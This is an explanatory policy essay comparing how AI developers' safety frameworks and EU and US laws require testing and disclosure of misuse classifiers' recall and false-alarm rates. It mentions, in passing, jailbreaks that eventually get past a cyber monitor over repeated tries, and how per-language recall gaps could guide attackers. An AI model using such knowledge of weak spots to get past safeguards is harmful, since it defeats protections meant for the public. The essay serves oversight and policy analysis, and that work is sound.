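The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, doesn't include the monitoring criterion. The criterion was part of the earlier policy, which Anthropic completely rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to increase transparency and accountability.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. Each report has to describe the safeguards and their effectiveness, and note any important changes since the last report. Reviews are more frequent than the old policy's yearly minimum, but Anthropic no longer has to say beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

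The policy keeps the bounties, red-teaming, access controls and searches for leaked jailbreaks. It also requires the classifiers to be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. This is the closest the policy comes to a measurable requirement for them, but it doesn't specify how to test robustness. A new classifier could block more of the old attacks while missing more new ones. The requirement also doesn't limit false alarms, so a classifier that refused 44% of traffic, as the early prototype did, could still meet it.

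Later versions mainly changed who can check the reports. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request an outside review. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made each redaction, but also lets it limit the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly revised the definitions of dangerous capabilities.

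An outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and is too redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), says the trust had not requested a review of the August report. He nevertheless praised Anthropic for disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, and the failure on the contractor platforms is a good example. Regular reporting revealed that failure, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's own investigation.

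### A promise to update the classifiers

In an October 2024 post on a web page about its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says its classifiers "will be regularly updated" using data from monitoring, bounties and red-teaming. The post describes safeguards Anthropic planned to build, and Anthropic calls these descriptions non-binding. ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), an entry in a database of company terms, wrongly presents the sentence as a promise made in the policy itself.

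Anthropic makes a similar promise on its Transparency Hub, where it now says that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. An earlier version mentioned only classifiers. Neither version gives a schedule or requires a test before and after each update, so a developer could keep this promise with an update that lowered recall.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

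*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy, which it has since replaced, scored highest at 34%. No company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate of 1%.

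Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, these safeguards are meant to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and limit access to trusted people. The framework suggests ways to test them but doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular one. Staff submit a report on the planned safeguards to an internal advisory group. Outsiders test the safeguards if OpenAI considers it necessary and good testing is available.

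Google DeepMind's framework scored highest for monitoring whether safeguards remain effective, because it explicitly provides for updating them based on what the company learns after release. But it doesn't require these updates or regular tests. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. OpenAI, for example, published recall and precision for its biology and cyber monitors even though its framework set no target for either.

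A numerical target would also need to specify whether it limits failures per attempt or over repeated attempts. OpenAI's cyber monitor might have met a 1% limit per attempt against the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, even though the jailbreak got answers to most requests within 200 tries.

### The error rate in EU platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, though small companies are exempt. The report must include indicators of the automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

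The law doesn't specify which error rate to use. Suppose a platform automatically checks 100 million posts and removes 100,000, including 10,000 that didn't break its rules. Users appeal 4,000 removals, and the platform restores 2,000 posts.

| What the platform might report | Rate |
|---|---|
| Mistaken removals, of all posts checked | 0.01% |
| Restored posts, of all removals | 2% |
| Mistaken removals, of all removals | 10% |
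| Restored posts, of all appeals | 50% |

All four describe the same system. The two based on appeals also depend on how easy it is to appeal, and none of the four includes harmful posts that the system missed. The choice of denominator similarly affected Meta's voluntary figures for mistaken removals.

The European Commission has introduced a common reporting template, and platforms began collecting data for it in July 2025. The template makes the reports easier to put side by side, but the figures are comparable only if platforms also use the same denominator and check their decisions in the same way. The law was written for content that users supply, so it is a poor fit for classifiers that check a chatbot's own answers.

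### The EU code for AI models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises what developers must do to follow the Code if their models could cause large-scale harm.

These developers have to keep monitoring their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering bounties, watching social media, keeping privacy-preserving logs and tracking violations of usage rules. Developers also have to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. Evaluators can use these versions to see how the model would have answered a request that a classifier blocked.

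The Code requires developers to review their safety framework at least once a year, or sooner if there is good reason to think it is no longer adequate, such as a fall in the safeguards' effectiveness. To notice a fall, a developer needs an earlier measurement to compare with, but the Code lets the developer choose the measure. The developer's criteria for acceptable risk must include measurable levels, but these can be based on the model's abilities instead of a classifier's recall or false alarms.

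Signatories send their full framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of completing or updating it. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when publication is needed to reduce risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

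California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on developers' written safety plans. Neither law specifies an error rate for classifiers.

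California's approach makes voluntary promises enforceable, but may also discourage precise ones. A company that promised to catch 95% of dangerous requests could be fined for catching 90%. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to maintain "robust" safeguards.

| Rule | What developers or platforms must assess | How often | Who checks | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
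| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Performance against evidence chosen in advance | At least yearly | Mainly Anthropic | Redacted report |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Effectiveness of safeguards | Every 3–6 months | Anthropic, sometimes outsiders | Redacted report |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Whether safeguards are sufficient | No fixed interval for classifiers | Internal group, sometimes outsiders | Reasons for major release decisions |
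| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Whether safeguards need updating | No fixed interval | Mainly Google DeepMind | No commitment to publish results |
| Digital Services Act | Accuracy and error rate of automated moderation | Yearly, or every six months for the largest platforms | The platform, plus auditors for the largest | Both figures |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks and safeguards after release | Framework review at least yearly | Developer, outside evaluators and AI Office | Summaries where needed |
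| California's SB 53 | What the developer's framework promises | Depends on the framework | State of California | The framework |

### Whether to publish error rates

The main argument for publishing error rates is that outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a developer has kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues add that measurable commitments make it easier to see when a company weakens its standards, and that one company's example can show others what is feasible. Disclosure can also help other developers find their own mistakes, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons for revealing the failure on the contractor platforms.

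Developers reply that details can help attackers. Anthropic redacted its May 2025 safeguards report partly for this reason and partly to protect company secrets and unfinished analyses. Its current policy also allows redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and privacy, and to meet legal obligations.

This objection is stronger for some figures than for others. Knowing a false positive rate barely helps attackers get a dangerous answer, so there is little safety reason to withhold it. Overall recall is slightly more useful to them, because they might try a model with low recall first. But they would still have to find a method that works, and OpenAI has already published recall below 80% for one of its cyber tests.

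Publishing detailed breakdowns is riskier than publishing overall rates. If a weapons classifier caught 95% of harmful requests in English but only 60% in another language, attackers who saw both figures would know which language to use. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish this kind of breakdown. That is reasonable for social media posts, where a single miss usually does limited harm, but dangerous for weapons requests. A developer could publish overall rates and give the breakdown confidentially to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

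A duty to publish recall could reward developers for choosing easy tests. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had higher recall on synthetic prompts than OpenAI's biology reasoning monitor had on deliberately difficult cases, but that doesn't show which classifier is better, because the tests were different. A useful disclosure rule would require developers to report how many test cases they used and how they chose and labelled them. It would also require them to run the old and new classifiers on the same cases after each update.
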